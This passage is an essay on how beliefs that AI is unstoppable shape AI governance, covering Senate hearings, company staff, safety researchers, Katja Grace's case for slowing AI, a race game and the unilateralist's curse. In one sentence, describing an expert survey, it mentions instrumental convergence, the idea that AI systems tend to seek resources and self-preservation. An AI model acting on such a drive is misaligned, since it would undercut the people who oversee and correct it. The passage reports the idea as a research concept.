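Legislators have formal power over AI, so the belief that it is unstoppable could do more harm among them than among the public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the statements into themes and found that technology industry witnesses often described AI as inevitable and that senators repeated the idea. William Dally of Nvidia said that the genie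 was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image in another hearing. After mentioning experts who wanted a pause, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach argues that this way of thinking led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. His record supports only the claim about slowing AI. He had ruled out a pause, but he kept working for safety by other means. In September 2023, less than two months after that remark, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. In 2025 they introduced a bill to make developers submit such models for government evaluation.

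He may also have meant that a pause lacked the votes, rather than that AI can't be stopped. A senator who thinks a pause has no chance of passing can reasonably spend his time on something else, but if enough senators reason this way, the pause fails because each expected the others to oppose it. Leach's study cannot separate these explanations, because it records what people said in public and has no comparison with hearings where nobody called AI inevitable. One person also chose and classified the quotations, so another reader might have found different themes.

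### Company staff

Inside companies, the best-documented problem is diffusion of responsibility. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) draws on interviews with product managers, who help decide what goes into a product and when it is ready. Some admitted they had done little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. This was more common in larger and more specialised organisations. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool he was using.

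These managers had a good deal of influence and did not see safety as part of their job. A rule naming the person who must approve a product might have changed that, but telling them that the course of technology is not fixed probably would not have.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics workers at technology companies, found that they had responsibility but little formal authority. They had to persuade colleagues whom the company judged by the success of its products. Pressing ethical concerns could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups, but they kept trying to change their companies.

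Their persistence is weak evidence against a simple link between powerlessness and giving up, because people who had lost hope might have left these jobs before anyone could interview them. Their lack of power also made their work less effective, whatever they believed. A company could raise their confidence with an inspiring talk without making them any more able to stop a release. In the 2026 open letter on pacing AI, employees dealt with part of this problem by acting together, since a large group is harder to punish than one person.

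### Safety researchers

No published study appears to measure whether safety researchers work less, or less well, when they feel unable to affect AI. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a few hundred of these researchers may matter more to the outcome than millions of members of the public.

Some studies come close to the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts. Those familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation, were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). But the survey measured how worried experts were, not how much influence they thought they had or how hard they worked. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed early signatories of the 2023 pause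 letter. Everyone they interviewed had already acted, so the interviews can't explain why others did not.

So far, the evidence on whether feeling powerless makes researchers do less safety work consists mostly of their own arguments. A useful study would ask researchers how much influence they think they have, then record over several years what they work on and whether they stay in the field.

### Grace's complaint

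The best-known of these arguments appears in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Katja Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, observed that people worried about AI had spent about fifteen years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence. When that proved hard, many dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating too many people. She called this a "can't do attitude" and said that if the field's founders had treated technical problems the same way, they would have given up in 2005.

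She also thought people were treating small forces as if they were infinite. They counted a temporary delay as no delay and called a regulation worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. She argued that a one-year delay would give eight billion people more time to learn, change their minds or reach agreements. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

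Grace used a simple game to question whether developers have to race. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds, he takes the other's 10 units. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building whatever the other does. Now suppose that any building carries a probability *p* of destroying everything both players own. If your rival holds back, building alone brings you 9 − 20*p* on average, and doing nothing brings you 0. If your rival builds, building brings you −1 − 10*p*, and doing nothing brings you −10. The best choice therefore depends on the danger:

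| Probability of destruction | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| Between 45% and 90% | Do whatever the rival does |
| Above 90% | Never build |

Grace worked through the case of a 50% risk, where a player should build only if the other will. In that range, the belief that a rival will never hold back can cause a race that neither side wants. Talking to the rival may be enough to prevent it. Grace acknowledged that the thresholds come from made-up payoffs. A developer who puts the risk at 10% would still build.

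Grace took some of her evidence that people can hold technologies back from Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who compiled a list of such cases and wrote about them in the essay *Paths Untaken*. Her own list includes human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and some genetic research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

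The list is good evidence that restraint sometimes happens. It also partly corrects the selection problem in lists of multiple discoveries. But it doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, since nobody has counted the failed attempts. Barnett and his colleagues would add that few of these technologies promised gains as quick as those from AI. The strep A case also shows that restraint can lead to deaths.

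### How the essay was received

Grace wrote that people tended to move towards her views when she discussed them in person, and that others had recently begun to think similarly. Three months after she published the essay, the pause letter publicly called for much the same thing. The essay may have made the idea more respectable among safety researchers, but the release of GPT-4 the week before the letter explains its timing at least as well.

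Matthew Barnett, whom Grace thanked for discussions, later co-wrote the Mechanize essay on technological determinism. Days after her essay appeared, he argued on an online forum that safety advocates should be wary of allying with people who want to restrict AI for other reasons, such as protecting artists' incomes. He warned that bad rules might slow AI without making it safer, and might be hard to repeal. Grace, by contrast, had argued that regulators who don't understand a technology can still slow it down. They disagreed about whether extra time alone is valuable. If it is, a clumsy law can help, but if safety depends on how people use the time, the details of the law matter a great deal.

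### When pessimism leads to work

Grace's essay is also evidence against the simple claim that feeling powerless reduces work on safety. The people she criticised had given up on slowing AI, but many were working extremely hard to make it safe. Yudkowsky argued that if the most careful companies stopped, a less careful one would build dangerous AI a year or so later. He saw this as a reason to solve the technical problem before that happened. Anthropic's founders also assumed that powerful AI was coming anyway, and hired safety researchers as a result.

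Pessimism can also move effort from technical research to policy. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, said it would prioritize policy and public communication because it had become very pessimistic that technical research would succeed in time. If people who lose hope in one approach switch to another, the total amount of safety work might not fall, though the work would suffer if everyone abandoned an approach that could have succeeded.

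Believing that AI can't be stopped can also lead people to build it. In 2015 Altman told Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop AI, and gave this as a reason to start a laboratory. How people respond seems to depend on what they think they can change. Altman's confidence that he could affect who built AI first probably sped up its development more than despair about stopping it did.

### The danger of too much confidence

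Overrating one's own influence or judgement can also do harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named one form of this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that is hard to undo, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Even if they all mean well, whoever is most optimistic about the results decides whether it happens.

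Suppose releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and each company able to release one has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. With one company, the chance of a harmful release is 10%. If five companies judge independently, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. The risk rises because there are more companies that could make the mistake, even though none of them has become more reckless.

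Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share their information and give weight to others' decisions to hold back. Someone who sees that four equally well-informed rivals have declined to release a similar model should consider whether they know of a reason not to. But deferring to the group can preserve a shared error, and the unilateralist's curse applies equally to vetoes. If any one of five regulators can block a useful medicine, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one will block it is 41%.

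The unilateralist's curse applies only to people who can act alone. A chief executive who can release a model has good reason to distrust his own confidence. A citizen who writes to a senator runs much less risk of doing harm through overconfidence, because the senator and many others have to agree before anything happens.
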